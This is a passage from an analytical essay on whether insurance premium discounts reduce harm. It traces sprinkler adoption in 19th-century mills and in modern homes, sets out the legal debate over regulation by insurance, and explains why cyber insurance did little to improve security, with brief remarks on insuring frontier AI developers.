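The discounts were also partly a result of the sprinklers' success. Dana says that insurers became willing to give larger discounts as it became more obvious that sprinklers put out fires. Mill owners could see this too, and some of them would have bought sprinklers for that reason even if the discount hadn't grown.

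Lane's 1886 offer would be a better test, if his company's policy registers survive. He gave 50% off to properties rated at 6 shillings or less per £100. Properties rated slightly higher didn't qualify, though they were presumably similar buildings. If many more owners installed sprinklers just below the cutoff than just above it, the larger discount would be the likely reason.

Insurers also influenced owners in ways other than price. Mill owners worried that sprinklers would leak, and some gave this as a reason not to buy them. In 1885 the factory mutuals wrote to plants that had sprinklers and got 224 replies. These reported 63 leaks, of which 43 had done no damage and 20 had done slight damage. No single mill owner could easily have collected that information. Atkinson also pestered people about sprinklers, which irritated at least one member.

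Discounts very probably sped up the spread of sprinklers, because payback times were short and sprinkler sellers thought they needed the discounts. But mill owners invented the device, tried it out and owned the first insurers to reward its use. Dana's view that the discount mattered more than any other cause is informed but untested.

### What insurers knew when they set the discounts

To price a discount from loss data, an insurer needs to know how many fires protected and unprotected mills have, and what those fires cost. Even the factory mutuals were new to this. Atkinson found no tables of past experience when he took over the Boston company in 1878. The next year he began sorting its losses into ten classes of property. In one class, losses had used up more than 60% of the premiums, and in another only 10%. But only three classes contained enough properties to support a rule, and in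 the others one large loss could distort the average for years.

British insurers' first evidence on sprinklers came from fires staged in Bolton by George Parmelee, who was selling the sprinklers. These tests proved that a new sprinkler with a working water supply could put out a fierce fire, but they couldn't show how often real mills would leave a valve shut or how well the sprinkler would work after ten years.

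Laboratory tests allowed a fairer comparison between makes. C. J. H. Woodbury, an inspector for Atkinson's company, tested 19 kinds of sprinkler head and published the results in 1884. Lee's *A brief history of automatic fire sprinkler systems* describes these as the first extensive sprinkler tests. Woodbury hung a large box upside down over a table and put the heads inside, with water pressure equivalent to 15 pounds per square inch. He then blew in steam to raise the temperature by 100 degrees in two minutes. When a head opened, an electric bell rang in the next room.

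Grinnell's head opened in 15 seconds on average, Parmelee's in 52 and the slowest in 85. Parmelee's spread water best at all four pressures that Woodbury tried. Woodbury also concluded in 1884 that the efficiency of sprinklers was "not liable to become impaired by time", though the version that Parmelee sold was then only about nine years old.

Woodbury's report also included the best evidence from real fires. Sprinklers had operated in 131 mill fires over seven years, with no known failure. A later comparison by the factory mutuals covers 1877 to 1887:

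| | Fires | Average loss per fire |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings with sprinklers | 205 | $1,081 |
| Buildings without sprinklers | 759 | $17,613 |

The average loss was 94% lower with sprinklers, but some of that gap may have other causes, since owners who installed sprinklers early may also have kept cleaner mills and better pumps. The mutuals counted only fires that began in a part of the building with sprinklers, which left out fires that started in an unprotected room and spread. The figures also don't include the number of mills with and without sprinklers, so they can't be used to calculate how often a protected mill caught fire.

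Most of this experience was with two makes of sprinkler head. Woodbury counted 219 fires by type of head from 1877 to 1885, and 185 of them involved Grinnell's or Parmelee's. Several other types had been involved in only two or three fires each.

### Fifteen fires without a failure

British insurers had much less loss data. The first fire that sprinklers put out in Britain was at a print works in Barrhead, Scotland, in July 1883. A single Parmelee head opened, and the damage was minor. The next was two years later, at the Alexandra Mill in Bolton. Workers tried hoses and buckets, but smoke drove them out. Twenty heads opened, and the insurers paid £915. Wormald thought they would have paid much less if the fire brigade had not turned the water on again after the fire was out.

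By March 1888 sprinklers had operated in 15 British fires, with marked success each time, according to Wormald. But a device that fails fairly often could still succeed 15 times in a row by luck.

Suppose sprinklers fail in a share *p* of fires. The chance that they get through *n* fires without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that fits the record at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

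*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 15 fires, this comes to about 18%. Sprinklers that failed in nearly one fire in five would still have had a one-in-twenty chance of producing the record that Wormald saw. Here is the same calculation at other dates:

| Record | Fires without a known failure | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, after July 1883 | 1 | 95% |
| Britain, after July 1885 | 2 | 78% |
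| Britain, March 1888 | 15 | 18% |
| American mills, 1884 | 131 | 2.3% |

Wormald doesn't date Lane's 20% discount exactly, but his account places it before the Bolton fire, so Lane could have based it on at most one British fire. Lane was relying on the staged fires, American experience and his surveyor's judgement.

The made-up mill from the first section has an expected loss of £300 a year without sprinklers. If sprinklers fail in 18% of fires, and those fires do as much damage as before, the failures alone cost the insurer £54 a year. An 80% discount leaves £60 a year for losses if the insurer's other costs shrink in proportion, so only £6 remains for all the fires that the sprinklers do control. A 50% discount leaves £150 for losses, which is plenty.

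The American figures supported larger discounts. If sprinklers cut the mill's expected loss by 94%, it falls to about £18. That justifies a 94% discount if the insurer's other costs fall in proportion, and a 56% discount if they don't fall at all. So the insurer could afford a 50% discount either way, but an 80% discount only if its other costs fell by more than half.

This fits Wormald's view that sprinklers justified a 50% discount, and that the 80% that competition produced was more than experience at the time supported. He predicted that insurers would make more money than they ever had if every factory, warehouse and shop in the country installed sprinklers and paid half the premium.

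### How insurers built up a record

A record of past fires is most useful when the installations in it are alike. Wormald's rules of 1885 helped make them alike by setting the same requirements for pipes and water supplies everywhere. Wormald says American insurers based their own rules on his. Lee dates the New England rules to 1887. In 1896 the National Fire Protection Association published common rules for the United States.

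Insurers also had to decide which sprinkler heads to accept, and they sometimes made mistakes. When Woodbury tested heads for the factory mutuals in 1886, the Buell head stuck in three of five trials. The mutuals still included a Buell head on that year's approved list, though it may have been a different model. The New England Insurance Exchange approved nine makes in 1892 and had dropped three of them by 1896.

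When Underwriters' Laboratories took over the stock insurers' testing in 1901, it tried to reproduce years of wear in a few months. Its engineers kept sprinkler heads under 300 pounds per square inch of pressure for 154 days. They exposed others to ammonia, chlorine and acid fumes, and covered some in paint or shellac to see whether they would still open.

Some defects took decades to appear. Woodbury wrote in 1884 that only lead had worked for the valve discs of sensitive sprinklers, but 35 years later Dana called lead one of the few unsuitable metals. The rim of the outlet slowly pressed a groove into the soft disc. Pushing the disc off could then take 100 pounds of pressure or more, even though the head could look perfectly sound from below.

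All of Grinnell's sprinkler heads from 1882 to 1888 had discs of lead or a similarly soft metal. These were the heads on sale in Britain when insurance discounts rose to 80%. They worked well for at least twenty years before inspectors condemned them all.

Dana prints the results of tests on 6,277 old heads that inspectors had taken from buildings, up to April 1918:

| Type of head | Heads tested | Share that failed |
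|---|---|---|
| Grinnell, soft metal disc (four models) | 355 | 33% |
| Grinnell, glass disc, 1890–1903 | 514 | 2.5% |
| Hibbard No. 2 | 97 | 29% |
| Hibbard No. 3 | 193 | 55% |
| Hibbard No. 3A | 599 | 32% |
| Hibbard No. 4 | 294 | 34% |

These rates are for old designs and don't describe sprinklers in general. A building may also survive a stuck head, because a neighboring head may open. But no insurer in the 1880s could have predicted these failures from a few years of fires in which sprinklers worked.

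Building Code Resource Library's *Fire Protection History Part 133.00* (2013) reprints the National Fire Protection Association's record for 1897 to 1906, which covers 4,426 fires with a known result. Sprinklers put out or held in check 4,148 of them (94%) and failed in the other 278. In most of the fires that were held in check, firefighters still needed hoses to put them out, according to *Fire Protection History Part 204.00*.

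A 6% failure rate is well under the 18% limit from the British record but more than twice the 2.3% limit from Woodbury's 131 fires. If his sprinklers had really failed 6% of the time, the chance of 131 fires without a failure would have been about one in 5,000, so the later fires were probably different and luck is a poor explanation. Sprinklers had spread to other kinds of building, some heads had aged, and the later compilers may have been stricter about what counted as a failure. The formula accounts for chance but assumes that future fires will resemble past ones.

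Sprinkler efficiency also depended on maintenance. In a 1913 paper quoted in Schulte's *Fire Protection History Part 7800*, F. J. T. Stewart of the New York Board of Fire Underwriters put sprinkler efficiency at about 95% over some fifteen years, and at about 98% excluding failures due to poor maintenance.

Modern figures are similar, although they depend on what the compilers count. *U.S. Experience with Sprinklers and Other Fire Extinguish Equipment* (2014) explains that American reports once put failures to operate at 16% of fires large enough to set sprinklers off. The old data included fires outside the area the sprinklers covered and other kinds of extinguishing system. With better records, the estimate fell to 7%. In Britain, Optimal Economics' *Optimal Sprinkler Report* (2019) found that sprinklers worked as intended in 94% of cases and controlled or put out the fire in 99%, presumably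 of the fires in which they worked.

The National Fire Protection Association (2019) found that American sprinklers operated effectively in 88% of the fires large enough to activate them. In 59% of the cases where they failed to operate, someone had shut the system off. Woodbury worried about this in 1884 and advised mill owners to fasten their valves open with a riveted strap instead of a lock and chain, because the key would get lost and anyone could cut the strap in an emergency.

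## Have premium discounts spread sprinklers beyond factories and warehouses?

Homes are a second test of whether premium discounts spread sprinklers. Home sprinklers are much like those in factories and warehouses, though their heads open faster and use less water. Insurers also now have far better evidence that sprinklers work.

Bieber's *Clear findings* summarises, for a German testing body, the National Fire Protection Association's latest figures, which cover American fires from 2017 to 2021. Sprinklers operated in 92% of the fires large enough to set them off and were effective in 97% of those, making them effective in 89% overall, about the same as in the association's 2019 report. Homes, including apartments, had 0.9 deaths per 1,000 fires with sprinklers and 8.3 without. NFPA Journal (2024) adds that the average property loss in home fires was 55% lower with sprinklers. Some of that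 gap is probably because homes with sprinklers tend to be newer.

The same figures show no reduction in property damage in factories and warehouses. Bieber attributes this to owners installing sprinklers where they expect the worst fires, so the figures compare dangerous buildings with sprinklers to safer buildings without them.

Few houses have sprinklers. Even counting apartments, sprinklers were present in only 7% of reported home fires. In 2003, 2% of one- and two-family homes had them, according to the Fire Protection Research Foundation's *Home Fire Sprinkler Cost Assessment* (2008). ProPublica's *Fire Fight* reports that builders put up roughly 4 million houses and duplexes in the eight years after 2008, most without sprinklers.

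### What a homeowner saves

Insurers surveyed for the Fire Protection Research Foundation study said they took between nothing and 10% off a home premium for sprinklers, with an average of 7%. The study also compared quotes for an imaginary house with and without sprinklers, and the saving averaged $22 a year, or 3.4%. FASNY (2025), the New York firefighters' association, says most insurers give 5%, and only on the fire part of the premium.

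Estimates of the cost vary widely. Sprinklers cost the builder between $2,386 and $16,061 in the 30 new houses that the Foundation's researchers priced, with an average of $1.61 per square foot protected. The trade magazine Contractor reports that a 2013 update found an average of $1.35. The Colorado Association of Home Builders, which is campaigning against sprinkler mandates, gives a range of $12,000 to $17,000 per home in *Fire Sprinklers in Single-Family Homes* (2026).

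The lowest figures come from *Benefit-Cost Analysis of Residential Fire Sprinkler Systems* (Butry, Brown and Fuller, 2007), a study by economists at the American standards institute NIST. They chose the cheapest kind of system, which shares its pipes with the household plumbing. They assumed a discount of 8%, worth $948 over 30 years, or about $60 a year at their interest rate of 4.8%. The consultancy Applied Analysis reran their model with local costs and fire records for a small Nevada city in a 2025 draft report, also titled *Benefit-Cost Analysis of Residential Fire Sprinkler Systems*.

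The payback rule used for the mill gives these results, ignoring interest:

| Building | Cost of sprinklers | Premium saving per year | Years to repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mill at the Boston company's 1878 rate, 50% discount | 1% of insured value | 0.43% of insured value | 2.4 |
| Small ranch house (Butry and colleagues) | $829 | $60 | 14 |
| Two-storey colonial house (Butry and colleagues) | $2,075 | $60 | 34 |
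| Average new house in Boulder City, Nevada (Applied Analysis) | $2,964 | $81 | 36 |
| House of average size and cost, actual quotes (Fire Protection Research Foundation) | about $6,600 | $22 | 300 |

The discount alone might justify the purchase only for the ranch house, where it is worth $948 and the sprinklers cost $829. Even that is doubtful, because Butry and colleagues used the same premium for all three house types, and a ranch house about a third the size of the colonial would probably cost less to insure.

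A mill's sprinklers cost about 1.2 times its annual premium. The colonial's cost nearly three times its annual premium, and those in the last row about ten times. So home premiums are low relative to the cost of installing sprinklers, but the percentage discount matters more. Mill owners got 50% or even 80% off their premiums, while homeowners get between 3% and 8%.

### Why insurers offer so little

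The discount is less stingy than it looks, because the average home has little fire damage to prevent. Butry and colleagues count 296,500 fires a year in one- and two-family homes between 2002 and 2005, with $5.3 billion of property damage a year, or about $17,900 per fire. About 0.36% of homes had a fire each year, so the expected damage was about $64 per home per year. They found that sprinklers reduced damage by 32% compared with smoke alarms alone, which would save each home an average of $21 a year.

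That is almost exactly the $22 that insurers offered in their quotes. The match is partly luck, because the calculation leaves out unreported fires and costs such as temporary housing. But it suggests insurers were passing on roughly what sprinklers saved them. The rest of a home premium covers storms, theft and other losses that sprinklers don't reduce.

Most insurers also cap the total discount for protective devices, usually at 10% to 20% of the premium, so an owner who already gets a discount for a burglar alarm and deadbolts may save less by adding sprinklers.

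Fear of water damage is a weaker explanation. The Fire Protection Research Foundation study looked for insurers that charged extra because sprinklers might leak, and found none. The standard American home policy treats sprinkler pipes like any other plumbing. Builders raise the objection more than insurers do. The Colorado Association of Home Builders cites about 10,000 home sprinkler activations a year caused by malfunctions and accidents rather than fires. Insurers might quietly account for these by offering a smaller discount, but the water is limited in a real fire, since Bieber reports that only one head opens in 85% of home fires.

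The largest benefit of home sprinklers is preventing deaths, which saves the insurer nothing because a home policy covers repairs to the house but not the death of someone who lived there. Butry and colleagues value the total benefit of sprinklers at $4,994 per house over 30 years. Deaths avoided make up $3,726 of this, or three-quarters, and the premium discount makes up 19%. Their figures imply about one fire death a year for every 34,000 homes, and a value of about $8 million for each life saved. Preventing deaths is therefore worth about $237 per house per year, eleven times the value of the property damage that sprinklers prevent.

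The value of lives saved can therefore decide whether sprinklers look worthwhile. Nobody died in a house fire in Boulder City from 2015 to 2024, so Applied Analysis counted no benefit from lives saved. The total benefit fell to $1,394, less than half the cost of the sprinklers, and the insurance discount made up 86% of it. But the city had only 48 house fires in those ten years. At the national death rate per fire, 48 fires would cause an average of 0.4 deaths, so a decade without any was the most likely result and is little evidence about the risk. When the consultancy used fire and death rates from the surrounding county and a lower installation cost, the benefits exceeded the cost by $425.

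### The builder pays and the owner saves

Sprinklers help households survive fires, so they have value even without an insurance discount. Butry and colleagues estimate that value at about $4,000 per household, more than sprinklers cost in any of the three house types. Yet in *The Economics of Residential Fire Sprinklers*, Butry (2014) attributes the scarcity of home sprinklers largely to economics. He notes that the benefits exceeded the costs only in recent studies that assumed a high value for each life and a low interest rate.

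Another obstacle is that the builder usually decides whether to install sprinklers and pays for them, while the buyer gets the lower premium and the protection. The builder can recover the money only if buyers will pay more for a house with sprinklers, and many have no strong view. In the survey *Public opinion concerning residential sprinkler systems for 1- and 2-family homes*, 75% of owners with sprinklers would want them in their next house. Among owners without them, 30% would, and 53% weren't sure. The owners with sprinklers may have come to like them after moving in, or may have chosen their houses because they already wanted sprinklers.

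Fitting sprinklers later costs much more, so the builder's choice tends to last as long as the house. Unlike a housebuilder, a Lancashire mill owner paid for both the sprinklers and the insurance, so he received the discount himself.

Wilsonville, Oregon, gave builders a more direct incentive, a credit of $1.21 per square foot, which covered more than half the cost of the sprinklers, according to the Fire Protection Research Foundation study. For a house of 2,005 square feet, the credit was $2,426. A homeowner saving $22 a year would take 110 years to save that much. The city also required sprinklers in the development concerned, so nobody can tell whether the credit alone would have been enough.

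### Fatal fires and local laws

Even Dana didn't expect the insurance discount to be enough on its own. His 1919 book has a chapter on sprinklers as a protection to life, and one of its topics is the "need of legislation".

The first national sprinkler standard, in 1896, was meant to protect property. A standard for houses came only in 1975. By then, synthetic furniture was making house fires grow faster and burn hotter, according to *Residential Fire Sprinkler Systems* by the International Code Council, which writes the model building codes that most American states and cities adapt.

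San Clemente, California, is usually credited with the first law requiring sprinklers in new homes. Thompson, in the fire service news site FireRescue1, dates it to 1980, although the International Code Council gives 1982. The Los Angeles Times' *Anaheim Ordinance* reported at the end of the 1980s that about 500 American communities required sprinklers in houses or apartments, up from half a dozen in 1981. Ronny Coleman, the San Clemente fire chief behind that law, later told FireRescue1 that he had counted more than 700 local ordinances before the national code took up the idea.

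Scottsdale, Arizona, has required sprinklers in new homes since 1986, and more than half of its housing now has them, according to Brandpoint (2026), a sponsored article in favour of home sprinklers. No American city seems to have come close to that share through insurance discounts. ProPublica reports that Scottsdale credited sprinklers with saving 13 lives by 2001. Average fire damage was about $3,500 in buildings with sprinklers and $45,000 in those without, though the buildings with sprinklers were also newer.

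Deadly fires often prompted laws requiring sprinklers in tall buildings. After a fire at the First Interstate Bank tower in Los Angeles killed one person in 1988, the fire chief in nearby Anaheim called for stricter rules. The Los Angeles Times' *Anaheim City Council Schedules Vote on Sprinkler Ordinance for Buildings* describes the resulting proposal to require sprinklers in 12 older high-rises as well as in new buildings.

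Hotels also had a commercial reason to install sprinklers, because a 1990 federal law required those that wanted business from government travellers to meet fire safety standards, including sprinklers in taller buildings. Many building codes also let developers use cheaper materials or build larger floor areas if they install sprinklers, which can cover the cost of the sprinklers before anyone buys insurance.

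Today sprinklers are common in new apartment buildings, along with self-closing doors and fire-safe materials. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Modern Multifamily Buildings Provide the Most Fire Protection* (2025) finds that apartment buildings built after 2000 are far safer in fires than other housing, but the effect of the sprinklers is hard to separate from that of the other features.

### Builders fight back

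In 2008 members of the International Code Council voted 1,282 to 470 to add a sprinkler requirement for all new one- and two-family homes to its model code. States and cities decide whether to adopt the model code. California and Maryland later required sprinklers in new homes, but by 2016 builders' groups had helped defeat mandates in at least 25 states, according to ProPublica.

South Carolina's code council adopted the sprinkler requirement in February 2010. The state's home builders spent more than $130,000 on lobbying that year, and in April the state House voted 89 to 19 to block it. The code council voted for sprinklers again in 2012, 6 to 3. The state fire marshal who had persuaded the council says the governor's office then pushed him to resign, and the council soon reversed its decision.

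Builders are still fighting sprinkler mandates. *New York State Builders Association Challenges Proposed Fire Sprinkler Mandate* (2024), from the builders' national association, NAHB, reports that its New York members opposed a new proposal there, arguing that most families in the state already couldn't afford a new home. They asked for incentives instead of a mandate.

The Colorado Association of Home Builders argues that new houses hardly need sprinklers. It says people survive 99.59% of home fires where hardwired smoke alarms are the only protection, and that sprinklers add less than 0.3 percentage points. But 99.59% leaves about four deaths per 1,000 fires, and a gain of nearly 0.3 points would prevent almost three of them. The association also points out that fire deaths in Maryland rose from 54 in 2012 to 73 in 2024 despite the mandate. This is weak evidence against sprinklers because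 the mandate covers only new houses, and most people live in older ones. The association's argument about cost is stronger. If sprinklers really add $15,000 to the price of a house, the $4,994 benefit that Butry and colleagues calculated would cover only about a third of that.

Neither side expects the insurance discount to settle the matter. Even if an insurer gave the owner of the colonial house a discount equal to the full $64 of expected fire damage each year, as if sprinklers prevented all of it, the sprinklers would take 32 years to pay for themselves. The mill insurers could afford discounts big enough to change an owner's mind because they paid when a mill burned down. A home insurer has no comparable saving to share when sprinklers keep a family alive, and an AI developer's insurer would have none when safety measures prevented harms its policies didn't cover. Where sprinklers have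 become normal in new houses, it is usually because a city or state required them.

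## When does insurance reduce harm, and why did cyber insurance fall short?

Insurers have offered sprinkler discounts to mill owners and homeowners, with very different results. Legal scholars disagree about which result is more typical. Some think insurers can reduce harm through prices, conditions and inspection, which they call regulation by insurance. Others think insurers mostly price risks and pay claims, and improve safety only in unusual markets.

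### Two views of insurers

In the Cato Institute's version of their article, Ben-Shahar and Logue argue that insurers can do much of a safety regulator's work, and sometimes do it better. An insurer profits when its customers avoid losses and loses money if it misjudges a risk, whereas a government agency that misjudges one doesn't pay for the damage.

Ben-Shahar and Logue's best example is the crash test. American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which tests how well new cars protect people in a crash and publishes ratings. The ratings help buyers choose safer cars, and manufacturers improve their designs in response. Ben-Shahar and Logue say the insurers' ratings are often stricter than the government's. The insurers also lobbied for compulsory airbags.

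Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, who are also law professors, replied in 2022 that insurers usually have too little to gain from making customers safer. As Trout explains, part of their argument is that competitors can take the benefit. Suppose the insurer of the made-up mill spends £100 finding out that sprinklers halve the expected loss and persuading the owner to install them. That lowers the premium from £500 to £250, but the insurer hopes to charge £270 for five years to recover its £100. A rival that spent nothing can offer the owner a £250 premium. The owner may also decide that a well-protected mill needs less insurance. An insurer that expects to lose business in these ways won't spend the £100.

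If they are right, insurers without competitors should do more to prevent losses. Trout cites a study of Swiss housing insurance that found monopoly insurers invested more in prevention. The crash tests also fit the argument, because car insurers share the institute's costs, so no company pays alone for research that its rivals use for free. Trout calls such cooperation the exception.

In some types of insurance, insurers hardly seem to try to reduce harm. One example is directors' and officers' insurance, which pays when someone sues a company's managers over how they ran it. Baker and Griffith (2006), cited by Trout, showed that these insurers often fail to take steps that could limit misconduct.

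Avraham and Porat's *The Dark Side of Insurance* (2023) suggests that insurers may even profit from more danger. When a cyber insurer pays a ransom, the money helps hackers carry out more attacks, which increase demand for cyber insurance. Insurers may profit this way over many years, but they lose money when attacks rise faster than premiums, as happened around 2020.

Abraham and Schwarcz also question what should count as success. A discount that gives the mill owner a reason to buy sprinklers may only restore an incentive that the insurance policy itself had weakened. Evidence that insurance reduces harm has to show that insured people take more care than they would without insurance.

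### Evidence from drivers and fuel tanks

Very little evidence passes that test. Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, studied a large American car insurer that offered customers a possible discount if they let it monitor their driving. The data covered more than a million customers from 2012 to 2016, according to *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market*, NBER's summary of the paper. Drivers who joined made 30% fewer claims while the insurer was monitoring them than afterwards.

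Safer drivers were more likely to join, but that doesn't explain the 30% drop, which compares the same drivers at different times. The improvement also faded after monitoring stopped, since a 30% drop during monitoring means claims were about 43% higher afterward.

Jin and Vasserman found that many drivers were reluctant to be monitored, so the insurer had to offer large discounts. They also simulated letting drivers take their monitoring data to another insurer. The company then had less reason to collect the data, and fewer drivers were monitored. This result is only simulated, but it supports Abraham and Schwarcz's point about competitors.

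Trout cites the fuel-tank study from the first section, in which costly leaks fell by more than 20%, as evidence that insurance reduces harm from large pollution accidents. But that study compared two kinds of cover, and the driving study compared insured drivers with and without monitoring. Both show that customers respond when an insurer monitors them or charges them for risk, but neither includes people with no cover.

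Studies of the effect of having insurance at all are less encouraging. Trout cites Cohen and Dehejia (2004), who found strong evidence from traffic deaths that car insurance makes drivers less careful. He also reports that insurance against small, frequent pollution sometimes seems to increase it, and at best reduces it slightly.

### Trout's two steps

Trout tries to work out when each side is right. He is now a research fellow at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, but he says in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026) that he finished the research before joining and that the company did not fund it.

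He starts by asking what makes a company careless before it buys any insurance. If a company already takes the right amount of care, an insurer can't improve on that, and the best it can do is cancel out the moral hazard it brings. Insurance has room to help only where something else has already distorted the company's incentives. Trout lists several such distortions, including these:

| Why a company takes too little care | What an insurer might do about it |
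|---|---|
| It could not pay for a disaster that it caused | Charge each year for the full expected loss |
| Competitors would copy its safety research | Fund research that helps all its customers |
| Its managers will have moved on before a rare disaster happens | Put the cost of the disaster into this year's premium |
| Its founders are overconfident | Supply a second opinion from someone with money at stake |
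| It expects the government to rescue it | Make it pay for some of the risk in advance |

Economists have studied the problem in the first row the most. They call a company judgment-proof if it can't pay the full damages it might owe. Suppose a company has £10 million and a 1% chance each year of causing £100 million of harm. The expected harm is £1 million a year, but the company can lose only £10 million, so its own expected loss is £100,000 a year.

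A precaution that costs £200,000 a year and halves the risk would prevent £500,000 of expected harm a year but save the company only £50,000, so the company won't take it. If the company held £100 million of cover at a price that matched its risk, the precaution would cut its premium by about £500,000, and the company would pay for it. But the company has no reason to buy that much cover voluntarily, which is why Trout thinks the law may have to require it.

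Trout expects insurers to have less effect where the victims are a company's own customers. People stop buying a power tool that injures its users, so the manufacturer already has a reason to make it safer. The neighbours of a leaking chemical plant have no such influence, so liability is the owner's main reason to consider them. He therefore thinks insurance could help most with rare, very large accidents that harm outsiders.

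In the second step, Trout asks whether the insurer can correct the distortion, starting with the type of customer. A manufacturer can give an insurer detailed records of its operations, while a household usually can't. An insurer also has more reason to put effort into one large policy than into many small ones. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get far more attention from insurers.

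The kind of risk also matters. Asbestos exposure in the 1950s and 1960s led to lawsuits decades later, after some of the companies responsible had closed. An insurer can't reward care with a lower premium next year if it won't learn for thirty years whether the customer was careful. A risk that changes quickly causes a similar problem, because last year's best precaution may no longer help much.

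Trout also looks at who owns the insurer and how much competition it faces. Nearly all the prominent successes involve mutuals, which their members own, and he thinks shared ownership is only part of the reason. The members also know each other's trade, which makes it harder to hide bad practice, and they can put pressure on careless members. The factory mutuals fit this description well. Stock insurers can also reduce harm if they specialise. Trout's example is the insurer of American nuclear plants, which employs nuclear engineers.

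Trout's examples of successful mutuals come from cases that scholars had chosen to write about, so they don't show how often mutuals succeed. Mutuals may also be more likely to form in trades whose members already take safety seriously. Zachariah Allen admitted only factories he thought were good risks, and their owners would probably have had fewer fires with any insurer.

Trout thinks frontier AI has many distortions for an insurer to correct. Developers are racing each other, a discovery that makes one company's models safer also helps its competitors, and one bad accident could ruin the whole industry's reputation. He finds little sign that the largest developers are judgment-proof in ordinary circumstances, though he says a big enough catastrophe would make them so. He is much less confident that insurers will correct these distortions, because he expects them by default to exclude the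 catastrophic risks where they could do the most good.

### Fewer claims without less harm

Liability insurers, like the companies they cover, can save money by making harm harder to prove instead of preventing it.

Suppose an insurer expects to pay £900,000 a year in claims from one company's accidents. A safety programme that costs £200,000 would prevent a third of the accidents. A lawyer who costs £50,000 could make a third of the claims fail. Either would cut the insurer's payments by £300,000, so the insurer makes £150,000 more by hiring the lawyer. But the people at risk of injury would prefer the safety programme, because it would prevent accidents.

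Trout calls this the most severe way for regulation by insurance to fail. One of his examples is insurance that protects employers when workers sue them for discrimination and similar wrongs. He cites Talesh (2015), which found that these insurers mostly coach employers to avoid lawsuits rather than to treat people better.

The gap also complicates the case for monopoly insurers. Courts often judge whether a company was negligent by comparing its conduct with normal practice in the industry. If a monopoly insurer pays for research that raises the normal standard, customers that fail to keep up become easier to sue, and the insurer has to cover those claims too. So it has a reason to bring the worst companies up to the existing standard, but less reason to raise that standard.

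Trout prefers to make companies pay for certain harms whether or not they were negligent, because that would leave less to dispute in court. Trout cites American workers' compensation laws, which made employers pay for workplace injuries without proof of fault. Most of these laws date from the 1910s, and injury rates fell by 50% between 1926 and 1945. That period also included the Depression, a world war and much new machinery, so the laws can't explain the whole decline. The evidence is better for basing an employer's premium on its past claims, the part of the system that resembles a sprinkler discount. Ben-Shahar and Logue report some direct evidence that this practice made workplaces safer, especially at larger firms.

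### What people hoped cyber insurance would do

Cyber insurance covers losses from computer break-ins and similar incidents. It is the most useful comparison for AI because it also covers a fast-changing technology with little loss data.

Cyber insurance grew out of a 2002 California law, the first in America to require companies to report breaches of personal information. Once people could find out that someone had stolen their data, they sued, and insurers began selling policies to cover the legal costs. Schwarcz and Wolff cite a 2015 Ponemon Institute study that put a breached company's average costs at $1.07 million for lawyers and lawsuits, $990,000 for detecting and investigating the breach, and $170,000 for notifying people. Legal costs made up nearly half of these costs, so insurers had good reason to concentrate on them.

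In October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security brought experts together in Washington to discuss how to expand the cyber insurance market. The department hoped insurers would use their claims records to find out which security measures worked, then offer discounts to companies that adopted them. Insurers also rewrite their policies every year, so in theory they could keep up with hackers better than a government that takes years to pass a regulation.

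The cyber insurance market grew and expanded from data breaches to other threats such as ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. But Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that it did little to make companies more secure.

### What cyber insurers asked and what they checked

A large company's computer network is much harder to inspect than a mill's sprinklers, because it contains many kinds of hardware and software, and a weakness in any of them may let an attacker in.

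So insurers used long questionnaires to ask companies whether they encrypted their data, installed software updates regularly and had a plan for dealing with an attack. Insurers also asked about multi-factor authentication, which requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication and still have some old accounts that needed only a password.

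Insurers knew there were better ways to check than questionnaires. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) explain in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that many kept using them because they feared annoying their clients. Brokers and customers wanted a quick and easy process, and an insurer that asked for a thorough inspection could lose the business to one that didn't. Abraham and Schwarcz's argument about competition implies much the same.

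As a result, most insurers based premiums on a company's revenue and industry. A company that spent heavily on security paid roughly the same as a careless one of the same size.

Even a proper discount might not have achieved much. Trout puts the typical annual premium for cyber cover at 0.05% to 0.5% of the policy limit. For a $10 million policy, that is $5,000 to $50,000 a year. A 10% discount would save the company $500 to $5,000 a year, which doesn't buy much security.

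### Loss data that went out of date

Insurers started with very few records of cyberattacks. Companies had to report stolen personal information, but they could usually keep other attacks secret, and most did, to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits. The earliest cyber policies mainly covered data breaches because insurers had more records of those than of other attacks.

The records that cyber insurers did build up lost their value quickly, because hackers change their methods when companies improve their defences. Cotton fires, by contrast, behaved much the same in 1887 as in 1877, so Woodbury's records of 131 fires were a reasonable guide to the next few years. In 2019 and 2020 a wave of ransomware claims surprised cyber insurers, who doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Schwarcz and Wolff take this as a sign that the insurers understood little about how to predict or prevent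 ransomware.

Trout blames the COVID-19 pandemic for most of the losses in 2020 and 2021, because criminals exploited public fear and the sudden move to remote work. He points out that insurers had coped with earlier shocks. The NotPetya attack of 2017 caused about $3 billion of insured losses, yet claims that year came to only 32.4% of the premiums cyber insurers collected. So insurers can charge roughly the right amount in total, even if they can't tell which customers are careful.

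Trout thinks even crude premiums do some good. A premium based on revenue rises as a company grows, so it discourages the company from expanding its risky business. But it gives the company no reason to do the same business more safely, which is what officials hoped for in 2012.

Insurers also worried about correlated losses, in which one cause hits many policyholders at once. A fire at a Lancashire mill didn't spread to mills in Yorkshire, but a flaw in Windows or Amazon's cloud service could affect customers in every country and industry. Many cyber insurers have responded by excluding attacks by foreign states or on critical infrastructure, and by strictly limiting how much cover they sell.

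### How lawyers kept breach findings from being shared

After a breach, the insurer often provides a lawyer to oversee the investigation. The lawyer's job is to protect the company in court, where a written account of its mistakes could help the people suing it. Schwarcz and Wolff say these lawyers sometimes don't want anyone to record or share which security measures were in place. Insurers therefore can't always tell from their own claims files which measures failed.

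Insurers' lawyers sometimes stop outside investigators from sharing their findings with a hacked company. Trout, who is on the other side of the debate, agrees that this happens. Withholding the findings lowers the risk of losing a lawsuit but raises the risk of another breach.

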